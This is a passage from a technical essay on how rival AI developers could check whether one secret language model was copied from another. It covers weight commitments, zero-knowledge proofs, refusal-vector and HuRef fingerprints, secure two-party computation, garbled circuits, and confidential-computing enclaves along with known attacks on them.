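4. For a comparison with an open model, the developer computes the cosine similarity between the two models' terms and publishes it with a second proof. Anyone who has the open model can check this proof.

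The fourth step applies when A's model is public and B's is secret, and it stops B from reporting a false score for its committed file.

As written, the protocol's proof ties X to the commitment but doesn't require the rows of X to come from the committed model's embedding table. B could commit to its real weights alongside a table of random numbers, and its terms would then look nothing like A's. The proof could prevent this by also checking each row of X against the embedding table, using a list of tokens that both sides had agreed on. This would add little work.

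A proof also can't improve the test it certifies. If B has disguised its copy with one of the rearrangements Zhu and colleagues found, B can still give a valid proof of a low score.

Zeng and colleagues report no proving time. Their experiments measure how well the fingerprints tell models apart, and the computing they list is mainly two hours on one graphics card to train the condensing network and eight days on four cards to run competing methods. HuRef is therefore good evidence that a descent test can be written as a statement to prove, but it doesn't show whether a developer could produce the proof with a practical amount of computing.

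A developer that has committed to its weights can also answer questions about them that arise later. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a scheme in which a developer commits to its weights and training data, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and afterwards proves the result of any calculation an auditor requests. A and B could therefore commit today and agree on a test later.

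### Publishing a hash that stays similar

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) describes a scheme in which the published fingerprint is a short string of bits. It uses the fact that most chat models have learned to refuse harmful requests. Xu and Sheng run a model on harmful and harmless prompts and average its internal state at the last token of each prompt, separately for the two groups. The difference between the averages is a direction in the model's internal space. They average this direction over the middle layers to get one list of numbers, the *refusal vector*.

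They then shorten the vector with a method called *SimHash*. It takes a fixed set of random vectors $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and records for each whether its product with the refusal vector v is negative (0) or not (1). If two models' hashes differ in d of their k bits, the similarity is

$$S = 1 - \frac{2d}{k}$$

For example, suppose v is (3, 4) for one model and (4, 3) for the other, and the four random vectors are (1, 0), (1, −1), (−1, 2) and (−2, 1). The products for the first model are 3, −1, 5 and −2, so its hash is 1010. The products for the second are 4, 1, 2 and −5, so its hash is 1110. One bit in four differs, so S is 0.5. The true cosine is 0.96, and four bits are far too few to estimate it. Xu and Sheng suggest 512 bits. With that many, S would be within about 0.09 of zero 95% of the time for two models whose refusal vectors are at right angles.

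Unlike SHA-256, SimHash gives similar models similar hashes, so the hashes can be compared, but a SimHash can't serve as a commitment. Xu and Sheng warn that an attacker might construct a different model with a matching hash. The developer therefore needs a separate commitment to its weights and a proof that the hash was computed from those weights. In Xu and Sheng's design, a setup step turns the hash calculation into arithmetic and produces two keys. The developer uses one to make the proof, and anyone can use the other to check it.

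The fingerprint did well on ordinary modifications. The refusal vectors of quantized, fine-tuned and merged versions of seven base models had a cosine similarity of 0.67 to 0.99 with those of their base models, while independently trained models stayed below 0.1. A pruned version of Llama 3.1-8B scored only about 0.3 against other descendants of the same model.

B could probably defeat the fingerprint just by shuffling the positions inside every embedding, as in the previous section. The shuffle would also rearrange the entries of the refusal vector, so its cosine similarity with A's vector would fall to about zero. Xu and Sheng acknowledge that they haven't tested the fingerprint against targeted attacks.

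Xu and Sheng argue that their calculation is easier to prove than HuRef's, which has to include generating an image. They seem to overlook the computation needed to obtain the refusal vector. Running a model takes about one multiplication per weight for each token, so 500 prompts of 20 tokens would take about 80 trillion multiplications for a model with 8 billion weights. Computing HuRef's terms for LLaMA-7B takes about 2 trillion. Nobody has timed either proof. Xu and Sheng call theirs a theoretical construct and say that applying such proofs to large models is an unsolved engineering problem.

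### Why checking is cheaper than computing

A prover can calculate an answer outside the proof, then prove only that the answer passes a check, which may take far fewer steps than proving the whole calculation. Each multiplication inside a proof takes much more computation than an ordinary one, so most efficiency gains in this field come from finding good checks.

The classic one is *Freivalds' check* for matrix products, which the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. Suppose B claims that

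$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

To check that XY = Z without multiplying the matrices X and Y, the verifier picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and compares X(Yr) with Zr. Here Yr is (17, 23), and multiplying that by X gives (63, 143). Zr is also (63, 143), so the claim passes.

If B had written 51 instead of 50, Zr would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. The check would miss this error only if the second entry of r were 0. Proof systems draw the entries of r from about $2^{254}$ numbers, so the chance of missing any error is negligible.

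Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, and checking the product takes about 50 million. The check works on longer products too. HuRef's feed-forward term passes if

$$M_f\,r = X(W_1(W_2(X^{T}r)))$$

where the right-hand side never multiplies two full matrices together. For one layer of LLaMA-7B, which has 11,008 hidden units, this takes about 140 million multiplications, while computing the term takes about 440 billion.

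B must not know r before fixing the product. If B knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of Z and still pass the check. So B first commits to all the matrices, including the claimed product, and only then learns r, from the verifier or from a hash of the commitments. B then proves, without revealing the matrices, that the check passes. ZKROWNN left out such shortcuts because the best-known ones need an exchange with the verifier. Wang uses a similar shortcut, which packs each matrix into sums weighted by powers of one random number, and applies the Fiat–Shamir heuristic to remove the exchange.

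Square roots and divisions are awkward to prove directly, but a proof that only compares the similarity with a threshold can avoid them. To show that the cosine of a and b is at least 0.8, the prover shows that a·b is positive and that $100(a\cdot b)^2 \ge 64\,(a\cdot a)(b\cdot b)$. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the two sides are 57,600 and 40,000, so the cosine meets the threshold.

The matching test of Zhu and colleagues looks harder, because the prover has to show that no other pairing of A's hidden units with B's has a higher total similarity. With five units there are 120 pairings to rule out, and with 14,336 units there are far too many to list. But a proof of optimality can be short. Suppose two units of A and two of B have these similarities:

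| | B's unit 1 | B's unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A's unit 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Pairing each unit with its namesake gives a total similarity of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, while the crossed pairing gives 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. To show that 1.5 is the highest possible total, the prover attaches a number called a *dual price* to each unit. Here A's units have prices 0.8 and 0.5, and B's have prices 0.2 and 0. The verifier checks that the two prices in every pair add up to at least the pair's similarity: 1.0 against 0.9, 0.8 against 0.8, 0.7 against 0.7, and 0.5 against 0.1. Any complete pairing uses each unit once, so its total similarity can't exceed the sum of all the prices, which is 1.5. The crossed pairing reaches that sum, so no other pairing can have a higher total.

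The standard algorithm for finding the best pairing also produces the dual variables ("prices") used to check it. For a layer of 14,336 units, the check takes about 206 million comparisons, while finding the pairing can take on the order of $14{,}336^3$, or 3 trillion, steps. Once the prover has scaled each unit's weights to length 1, the table of similarities is a matrix product, so Freivalds' check can cover it. The proof also needs a rule for ties, since rounding weights to whole numbers could leave several pairings equally good and let the prover choose the one that suits it. To prove the robust version of the test, which withstands reordering, the prover would also have to prove what both models computed on the shared text.

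### When both models are secret

If A's and B's models are both secret, neither party can generate the proof alone, because the witness consists of both sets of weights and the random strings from both commitments. Even if B had stolen A's weights, it wouldn't have the random string from A's commitment. This is why HuRef proves similarity scores only for comparisons with open models.

*ZKPROV* (2025), a scheme for proving which data a model learned from, includes a proof that adding a committed set of weight differences to a base model gives the fine-tuned one. A single provider holds everything the proof conceals, whereas two rivals would each hold their own secret weights. The proof also wouldn't establish that one rival's model descends from the other's, since such a set of differences exists between any two models of the same shape.

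Ozdemir and Boneh, in *Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs*, remove the limit by splitting the prover's job among several parties who don't trust one another. Each party contributes its own secrets to a joint computation that outputs one ordinary proof. *Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (2024) defines secrecy for this setting to mean that colluding provers, up to a tolerated number, learn nothing about the others' secrets except that the full witness is valid. The parties still have to run a resource-intensive secure computation, but outsiders can verify the result.

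A and B can avoid joint computation if each publishes a fingerprint of its model and a proof that the fingerprint was computed correctly. Each proof needs only one party's secrets, and anyone can compare the two fingerprints afterwards. HuRef was designed for this kind of use, with every developer publishing its fingerprint as an image so that suspicious resemblances stand out.

But the two sides give up some precision, because a fingerprint contains much less information than the weights. Each must also publish something computed from its secret model, whereas a joint protocol could output only a verdict. The fixed recipe also helps a thief: if B copied A's model, it has A's weights, so it can compute both fingerprints privately and keep modifying its copy until they differ. To make this harder, A and B could choose part of the recipe, such as the prompts or tokens, at random after both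 have committed to their weights. This doesn't help against a disguise that works for every choice, such as shuffling the embeddings to change a refusal vector.

### How long the secrets stay safe

The guarantees depend on certain mathematical problems being hard. With a SHA-256 commitment, both binding and hiding depend on the strength of the hash function.

The commitments that Zeng and colleagues cite rest on a different problem, the *discrete logarithm*, which the powers of 2 in the earlier example can illustrate. To commit to the digit 7, B picks a random number, such as 5, and publishes the remainder of $2^7 \times 3^5$ after division by 23, which is 8. But $2^4 \times 3^4$ also leaves 8, so B could later claim that the digit was 4. To find this second pair of exponents, B would use the fact that $2^8$ leaves a remainder of 3. Finding the exponent 8 from the number 3 is a discrete logarithm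 problem. The problem is easy with 23. As far as cryptographers knew until recently, it was infeasible with a well-chosen *elliptic curve*, a set of points that combine by a rule resembling multiplication.

This design, known as a *Pedersen commitment*, hides B's digit even from someone with unlimited computing power, because every possible digit has some random number that produces an 8. If discrete logarithms became easy to compute, B could cheat by claiming to have committed to a different digit, but A still couldn't read the secret. Similarly, a break in Groth16 would let people prove false statements, but old proofs still wouldn't leak secret information.

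That matters because binding only has to hold until the dispute is over, while hiding has to hold for as long as the weights are worth protecting. B can't recall a published value, and anyone can store it and attack it later. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) has secrets that it wants to keep for 75 years or more. Few companies would need that long for a model, but a government might. Breaking one short commitment would do limited damage, because 32 bytes can't contain billions of weights. An attacker could at most confirm a guess, such as that a leaked file was the committed model. Breaking the encryption on copies of the weights would reveal much more.

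In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a shortened version of the cipher AES, neither of which affects the commitments here. A result from late October 2026 does bear on the assumption that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. According to kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, researchers in Bochum posted an algorithm for ordinary computers that finds them on elliptic curves in subexponential time. This means that making the numbers longer adds less security than cryptographers had assumed, but it doesn't by itself mean that anyone can break the sizes in use.

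In early December, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to newer algorithms faster, after AI companies had disclosed discoveries, still secret in their details, about cryptography now in use. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He notes that the NSA tells operators in the advisory to look for pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of about that size. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident about what the advisory implies, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already favored larger curves. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat", according to reports collected by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

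If Valsorda is right, ZKROWNN and Wang's system are both directly exposed, because ZKROWNN runs Groth16 on the pairing curve BN128 and Wang's system uses curves of similar size. Someone with the undisclosed attack might be able to forge a proof that a copied model was independent. If B had published its proof years earlier, with a reliable date, that proof would still be good evidence.

A and B could avoid the question by using commitments and proofs that rely only on hash functions. None of the examples of suspect algorithms that Valsorda quotes from the advisory is a hash function. Hash-based proofs are often a hundred kilobytes or more, compared with about 130 bytes for Groth16, but that is still tiny next to a model.

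## Secure computation between two parties with secret models

Secure two-party computation replaces a trusted person who would take both models and reveal only whether one descends from the other. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) defines a protocol as secure if a dishonest participant can't achieve anything it couldn't also achieve when dealing with the trusted person.

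Andrew Yao introduced secure computation in the early 1980s with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Danish sugar beet farmers later used a version of it to bid for contracts without revealing their costs to Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed the beets. Three parties ran that auction: Danisco, the farmers' association and a research project. Some of the most efficient protocols keep inputs secret only if fewer than half of the parties work against the others. When there are only two parties, one working against the other is already half, so A and B need different methods.

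### Multiplying numbers that neither side can see

The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96. Each party can divide its own list by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, here 5, which gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The cosine of the scaled lists is their *inner product*, the sum of the products of matching entries, so A and B don't have to compute square roots or divisions together. If they also multiply every entry by 10 to get whole numbers, the lists become (6, 8) and (8, 6), the inner product becomes 96, and a limit of 0.8 becomes 80.

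*Secret sharing* splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing about it on their own. In this example, all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. To share its 6, A picks a random number, 35, sends it to B and keeps 71, since 71 + 35 = 106, which becomes 6. B can't learn anything from the 35, because A was equally likely to send 35 whatever A's weight was. B shares its 8 by sending 20 and keeping 88.

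Adding shared numbers takes no communication. A adds its two shares and gets 91, and B adds its two and gets 23. These sum to 114, which is 14 modulo 100, the same as 6 + 8. Multiplication is harder, because each party would need the other's shares. In 1991 Donald Beaver showed how to avoid this using a *Beaver triple*, which consists of two random numbers u and v and their product w, all split into shares before the computation begins.

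| | Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's number x | 6 | 71 | 35 |
| B's number y | 8 | 20 | 88 |
| Random number u | 4 | 31 | 73 |
| Random number v | 5 | 62 | 43 |
| Product w = uv | 20 | 90 | 30 |

The parties now reveal two differences, d = x − u and e = y − v. For d, A announces 71 − 31 = 40 and B announces 35 − 73, which becomes 62, so d is 2. For e they announce 58 and 45, so e is 3. These values don't give away x or y, because u and v are random and act as masks. The product follows from

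$$xy=(d+u)(e+v)=de+dv+eu+w$$

Both parties know d and e, so each can compute its share alone. A computes 2 × 3 + 2 × 62 + 3 × 31 + 90 = 313 and keeps the last two digits, 13. B leaves out the first term, computes 2 × 43 + 3 × 73 + 30 = 335, and keeps 35. The shares add up to 48, which is 6 × 8, and neither party has seen this product.

The second pair of entries, 8 and 6, needs a new triple. If the parties used the same u for two of A's weights, the difference between the two announcements would equal the difference between the weights. Suppose the shares of the second product are 70 and 78. Each party adds its shares of the two products, which gives A 83 and B 13. These add up to 96, the inner product. Longer lists work the same way, with one triple for each pair of entries.

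Slides from a Stanford course say the triples can come from a separate dealer or from a preparatory protocol between the parties. The dealer never sees any weights, but A and B have to trust it not to collude with either of them. If it told A that v was 5, A could add the public e, which is 3, and get B's number, 8. The preparatory protocol removes the dealer but takes much more computation. A and B can run it before either has chosen its inputs.

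### A verdict from a garbled circuit

A and B now hold 83 and 13 and want to learn only whether the sum, 96, is at least 80. Yao's *garbled circuits* work well for this comparison, which is hard to do on the shares directly because each share is random whatever the sum is.

A circuit here is a calculation broken down into *gates*, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. To garble it, A picks two random keys for each input and two for the output, with one key in each pair standing for 0 and the other for 1. For each of the four input combinations, A encrypts the correct output key with the two matching input keys. A then sends B the four encrypted entries in shuffled order.

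Suppose A's bit is 1 and B's is 0. A sends the key for its 1, which looks like a random string to B. B also needs the key for its 0, but it can't ask for that key without revealing its bit, and if A sent both keys, B could try both inputs. *Oblivious transfer* lets B receive one of the two keys without A learning which, and without B learning anything about the other. B can then unlock exactly one entry, which contains an output key to use in the next gate. B doesn't know what any key stands for until the last gate, where A supplies a table that translates the final key into a 0 or 1.

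The circuit for the verdict adds the shares, drops the hundreds digit and compares the result with 80. With only two digits, a cosine of −0.10 would appear as 90 and exceed the limit, so in practice the parties would use numbers of about 64 bits. At that size the circuit needs roughly 130 AND gates, and with a standard optimization the other gates need no encryption.

Garbled circuits can compute any function, so A and B could also use one for the inner product. But multiplying two 32-bit numbers in the ordinary way takes over a thousand AND gates, whereas secret sharing uses up one triple. Multiplying with shares and switching to a garbled circuit for the comparison is therefore sensible.

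### Homomorphic encryption

*Homomorphic encryption* lets someone calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If a scheme allows addition, adding eight copies of an encrypted 6 gives an encrypted 48. A can encrypt its list with its own key and send it to B. B multiplies each encrypted entry by its own number, adds up the results to get an encrypted 96, then adds a random number, say 87, and returns the total. A decrypts it and gets 183, which is 83 modulo 100, and B keeps −87, which is 13 modulo 100. The triples produced the same shares, so A and B can use them as inputs to the garbled circuit.

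*Fully* homomorphic schemes can also multiply two encrypted numbers, and could in principle run a whole descent test. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2018 that these schemes were thousands of times slower than secure two-party computation in typical uses, but needed less communication. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) describes CKKS, which encrypts whole lists at once. For security, CKKS adds a small error to each encrypted list. The error grows with every operation and eventually makes the result unreadable unless the user runs a refreshing step. CKKS can compute one inner product well before that happens, but the error might move a score very close to the test's threshold to the wrong side.

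Encryption alone doesn't stop the party doing the calculation from cheating. Sperling and Kulkarni consider an outside server that runs one company's encrypted model on a client's encrypted data, where company and client must both help to decrypt the answer. A server working with the client can return the encrypted model weights in place of the answer. The company can't see what it is helping to decrypt, so it unknowingly hands over its own model. The same could happen to A if B did the calculation under a joint key.

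One proposed remedy is for the company to hide test questions among the data and refuse to help decrypt if the answers come back wrong. For a model of 32,000 weights, the calculated chance of failure is about 1.5 in 10^28.

In both approaches, a party could store the messages it receives and try to break the cryptography later. The shares themselves hide a number perfectly, but oblivious transfer and the usual ways of making triples without a dealer depend on public-key cryptography. If A and B used elliptic curves for that and the doubts about them proved justified, B could recover A's inputs from its stored messages. Homomorphic schemes such as CKKS rely instead on problems involving *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

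### The full protocol

A and B can combine these methods with the commitments and proofs from the previous section.

1. They agree on the test, the rounding, the limit and who receives the verdict.
2. Each publishes a commitment to its weights.
3. They draw the test's tokens or prompts at random. Each commits to a random string, both open their strings, and the two strings together determine the draw.
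4. Each computes its fingerprint on its own machines, scales it to length 1 and publishes a commitment to it.
5. Each publishes a zero-knowledge proof that its committed fingerprint comes from its committed weights.
6. They split both fingerprints into shares, check that the shares match the commitments, and compute the inner product with triples.
7. A garbled circuit adds the two final shares, compares the sum with the limit and outputs one bit.

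In this *hybrid protocol*, A and B compute as little as possible jointly. With HuRef's six tables as the fingerprint, step 6 takes about 100 million multiplications, while computing the tables for LLaMA-7B takes about 2 trillion. If A and B ran the whole test jointly, they would also need a triple for each of those 2 trillion multiplications, 20,000 times as many as for the inner product. In the hybrid, each party computes its own tables on ordinary hardware at full speed and can use shortcuts such as Freivalds' check to prove it did so correctly. The fingerprints also stay hidden.

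The joint computation can be even smaller. Two parties could compute the 512-bit hashes that Xu and Sheng suggest, keep them secret instead of publishing them, and count the differing bits in a garbled circuit of about 500 AND gates. This would not fix the hashes' weaknesses as fingerprints.

Most of the difficulty is now in step 5, since no one has timed such a proof for a large model. Step 6 also needs care, because the proof is worthless if B splits a different fingerprint into shares from the one it covers.

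No published protocol appears to test descent between two secret language models. The closest is *Preserving model privacy for machine learning in distributed systems* (2018), which compares two secret *support vector machines*. These much simpler models divide data into two classes, with a flat boundary in the basic case. Each party computes the direction of its boundary and the boundary's center within an agreed region. The protocol, which uses oblivious transfer, combines the angle between the boundaries and the distance between their centers into one score.

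That score wouldn't be evidence of copying, because training a support vector machine doesn't start from random weights, and two people who train a linear one on the same data with the same settings get the same boundary. The protocol also assumes that both parties follow the rules, and one party sends the other the squared lengths of its secret lists unmasked. The protocol does show that people have wanted to compare private models before, and that the comparison reduces to a few inner products.

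*PrivaDE* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which one party has a secret model and the other has secret data that it wants to sell. The two parties jointly compute a score for how useful the data would be to the model.

### Tests that don't fit

The hybrid works when each party can, on its own, reduce its model to a list of numbers, and the comparison is an inner product of the two lists. Several tests fit, including TrFP, which produces at most 19,200 numbers for a 32-layer model and compares the lists by their cosine. CKA, the measure used in AttnDiff, also fits. Each party can make a table of how similar its model's responses are for every pair of prompts and adjust that table on its own, and CKA is the cosine between the two adjusted tables. For both tests, though, the proof in step 5 would have to cover what the model computed on every prompt.

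The matching test of Zhu and colleagues doesn't suit secure two-party computation because it compares every hidden unit of A with every hidden unit of B, which neither party can do alone. A layer of Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units with 4,096 incoming weights each, so the two parties would have to do about 840 billion multiplications jointly for each layer.

Pairing off the units takes even longer. On an ordinary computer, the algorithm compares some of the similarities and uses the results to decide what to do next. In a joint computation, neither party may see those decisions, because each one reveals something about the similarities. The protocol therefore has to carry out every possible branch and hide which entry it reads from the table of similarities. Reading the whole table each time would hide this, but *oblivious memory* does so more efficiently. Evans and colleagues report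 an average of 6.3 seconds per access for a system with about 4 billion entries. The table for one layer has only about 206 million entries, but finding the best pairing can take trillions of steps.

A and B could save time by revealing the comparisons as they go. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness-Guided Testing* (2026) criticizes earlier joint search protocols for doing this, because the comparisons leak statistical information about the private data. Its own protocol, which searches for inputs that make a control system fail, keeps the comparisons hidden.

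The dual prices from the previous section don't help either. They make it easy to check a pairing once someone has found it, but here no one has the table of similarities needed to find it outside the protocol. The robust version has this problem for both of its pairings in each layer.

Sorting raises similar difficulties, since an ordinary sorting program also chooses its next step based on the data. But the permutation test can avoid sorting because it only requires counting the reordered copies that score higher than the real model, which takes 99 comparisons for 99 copies. If the shuffles are public, A and B can each reorder their own shares of A's weights without exchanging messages. They would still have to compute 100 inner products over all the weights.

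### Parties who pry and parties who cheat

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of dishonest participant. An *honest-but-curious* party follows the protocol exactly but studies every message for clues about the other's input. A *malicious* party does whatever helps it, including sending false messages. The methods described so far for shares and garbled circuits protect A and B against an honest-but-curious party but not against a malicious one.

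B can cheat simply by subtracting a number from its own share before entering it in the circuit. If the shares are 83 and 13 and B subtracts 40, the sum falls from 96 to 56 and the verdict becomes "not related". B doesn't need to know A's share to do this.

The usual defense gives every shared number a tag, which is the number multiplied by a secret key that neither party knows. The parties also hold shares of the tag. If B changes a number, it also has to change the tag by the right amount, which it can't work out without the key. If the numbers come from a large enough range, B has almost no chance of guessing that amount.

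The party that builds the garbled circuit has more ways to cheat. A could send a circuit that outputs the first bit of B's input instead of the verdict, and B couldn't tell by looking at it. To guard against this, the *cut-and-choose* method has A send many garbled copies. B picks some at random, and A opens those for inspection. If they are all correct, B evaluates the rest and takes the majority answer. To keep A's chance of cheating successfully below about one in a trillion, A has to send around 125 copies, of which B checks about 75. A later technique reveals A's input to B if A cheats, and needs only 40 copies.

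When the copies disagree, B must carry on and take the majority answer, even though it knows that A is cheating. A could have built a faulty copy that gives a wrong answer only if the first bit of B's input is 1. If B stopped, A would learn that bit.

De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) measured the performance of many protocols and name high overhead as one reason few people use secure computation, especially with protection against malicious parties. The hybrid keeps this overhead down, since 125 copies of a 130-gate circuit come to only about 16,000 gates. Garbling the entire test 125 times would take far more computation.

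Companies with reputations to protect might accept *covert security*, a guarantee that requires less computation. If A sends two copies of the circuit and B opens one at random, B catches a faulty copy half the time. In an extended version, A signs its messages, and B can turn a faulty message into a certificate of cheating that anyone can check without learning anything about B's data. In a dispute over theft, such a certificate could hurt A more than an unfavorable verdict.

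None of these defenses stops B from entering false data. Under the standard definition, a malicious party may choose any input, because it could also have lied to the trusted person. Only the commitments and proofs in steps 2 to 6 tie the input to a particular file.

### Who learns the verdict first

The messages in a two-party protocol can't all arrive at once, so one party learns the result before the other. If B learns first that the models are related, it can disconnect, claim a network failure and leave A without a result. If A learns first that they are not related, it can do the same and withhold the result that would clear B.

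Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol can remove this problem entirely. His proof concerns two parties who want to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages. At any point in the exchange, each party has a result it would announce if the other disappeared. These results are unrelated at the start and identical at the end. But each message informs only the party that receives it, so at some point one party must know more about the outcome than the other, and it can quit if it dislikes the likely outcome. More messages make this advantage smaller but can't eliminate it.

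A descent test has the same limit, because two parties could use it to toss a coin. Suppose A and B each secretly pick one of two unrelated public models at random and run the test on their choices. The test returns "related" if they picked the same model, which happens exactly half the time, and neither party can influence the odds. A protocol that always gave the verdict to both parties or to neither would therefore let them toss a fair coin, which Cleve showed to be impossible.

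Designers of malicious-secure protocols therefore usually settle for *security with abort*. A cheater may see the output first and stop the other party from getting it, but can't make that party accept a false result or reveal more of its input. The random draw in step 3 has the same weakness, because the second party to open its string already knows the outcome and might refuse to open its own if the chosen prompts look unfavorable.

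A and B can discourage quitting by agreeing beforehand that whoever stops after the commitments loses the dispute or forfeits a large deposit. They then need a way to establish who stopped. Even if B signs every message it sends, A can't use those signatures to prove that B stopped sending them. The parties could post their messages to a public log with deadlines, so that anyone could see whose message was missing.

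The parties can also release the verdict gradually. The protocol gives both sides an encrypted verdict and splits the key so that each has half of what the other needs. They then take turns revealing one bit at a time. If B stops early, it is at most one bit ahead, so A has to search at most about twice as many possible keys. The method works best between parties with similar computing power. If B has a thousand times as much as A, it can stop when about 50 bits are missing and find the rest long before A does.

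A third option is to leave a sealed copy of the verdict with an outsider, who never receives the models or the fingerprints. The outsider opens the copy only if one side quits the protocol. But A and B would have to agree on someone they both trust to follow this rule.

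## Third parties, enclaves and jointly guarded rooms

If A and B let an outsider hold both models, they can do without most of this cryptography. The outsider can put both files on one computer and run an ordinary descent test. A standard processor can compute HuRef's tables for LLaMA-7B within about a minute. The hard part is making sure the weights never leave that computer.

### A neutral expert

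The outsider can be an expert whom a court appoints or A and B agree on. A protective order limits who may see the material, restricts its use to the case and requires the expert to return or destroy it afterwards. In software disputes, courts often also provide for a locked room where the other side's experts can read source code on an offline computer but can't copy it. A and B could bring their weights to a similar room and have the expert report only the verdict.

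An expert can also handle unexpected cases. If the two models have different numbers of layers, or only their embeddings match, a protocol would return whatever its designers chose for that case. An expert can try another test, examine the models part by part and explain the result to a judge.

When StubHub tried to hire the settlement expert, Calendar Research had reason to worry about what the expert remembered. Nobody can memorize a hundred billion weights, so guards who search people at the door protect a model better than they would protect a formula. They would have to search carefully, because a trillion weights at one byte each fill one terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

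A court can order an expert not to copy the weights, but it can only punish the copying afterwards. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a rule of thumb that punishment is enough when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If the weights are worth $1 billion to a buyer and the chance of tracing the leak is one half, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion, which no expert could pay. The chance of tracing the leak may also be much lower, since A might discover it only by running a descent test on the buyer's next model.

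A and B can limit the harm from a leak by showing the expert fewer weights. HuRef needs only the embedding table and the last two layers, about 8% of the weights in LLaMA-7B. To be able to reveal only those, B hashes each table of weights separately, using a different random string for each, and publishes one hash of the whole list of hashes. Later B gives the expert the needed tables, their random strings and the list. The expert recomputes the hashes for those tables and checks that the list containing them hashes to the published value. If these tables leaked, nobody could run the model from them, but the expert also couldn't detect copying in the other layers.

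### An enclave

An enclave replaces the expert with one agreed program, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the machine's operating system never holds. A and B could use one like this:

1. They agree on the source code of the test, and each compiles it. Both should get the same file, and its hash is the *measurement* they expect to see.
2. The machine loads the program, which creates a fresh pair of keys inside the enclave. One key locks data, and the other unlocks it and never leaves.
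3. The chip signs an attestation containing the measurement, the locking key and random numbers that A and B have just sent. The random numbers prevent anyone from reusing an old attestation.
4. A and B check that the signature leads back to the chip's manufacturer and that the measurement is the right one.
5. Each encrypts its weights with the locking key and sends them, along with the random string from its commitment.
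6. The program decrypts both files, checks them against the published commitments and runs the test.
7. The program signs the verdict, sends it to both sides, overwrites the weights and destroys its keys.

If someone changed the limit in the code from 0.5 to 0.9, the measurement would change and A and B would refuse to send anything. But the attestation establishes only which program is running. If B wrote the program, B could make it add a ten-digit "job number" to the verdict and fill that number with digits from A's weights. A therefore has to read the code and insist that the output is a single bit.

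*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot program in which the UK AI Security Institute used such features to run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Such an evaluation combines one party's secret model with another party's secret data, so a descent test, which combines two parties' secret models, would not be very different.

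#### Enclaves on AI chips in 2026

Nvidia's Hopper generation made enclaves commercially available on AI chips. Large models need several chips, but a customer who wanted more than one protected Hopper chip had to take the whole group attached to a machine. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that the newer Blackwell B300 can split a shared group into protected sets of 1, 2, 4 or 8 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Blackwell systems also encrypt the links between chips, and that each chip releases its session keys only after attestation passes.

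Customers still can't check everything. *The Serialized Bridge* notes that the attestation leaves out the program that manages the network between the chips, its settings and the routing tables. Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every connection among its 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, according to VentureBeat. But in June, a talk on Nvidia's attestation system at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) still listed the challenge of attesting all those parts as one trusted system.

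A descent test can avoid some of these difficulties. HuRef's calculation fits in an enclave on an ordinary processor and needs no AI chips. Tests that run text through both models can load one model at a time and keep only the measurements.

#### Attacks on the machine

Enclaves protect data from a machine's software much better than from a person who can open the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, a cheap physical attack that defeats the latest enclaves from all three major chipmakers. SecurityWeek reports that it also breaks attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which rely on an Intel or AMD processor for their security. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't meant to resist attackers with physical access.

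If the machine is in B's building, A has to assume that B could forge an attestation. B could present a valid-looking signature from a machine whose enclave no longer hides anything. A would then send encrypted weights that B could decrypt, and would lose both the secrecy of its model and its case.

B might not even need access to the machine that A has checked to get A's weights. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks that silently redirect a connection. The user verifies a genuine enclave but then encrypts data for a compromised machine elsewhere. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. A and B could avoid the problem by carrying their weights to the machine and loading them there directly.

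Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips will be robust. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD enclaves and related security hardware. Owners often can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and could have to replace millions of chips. If A is American and B is Chinese, at least one of them also has to trust a chip whose designer or manufacturer it regards as an adversary.

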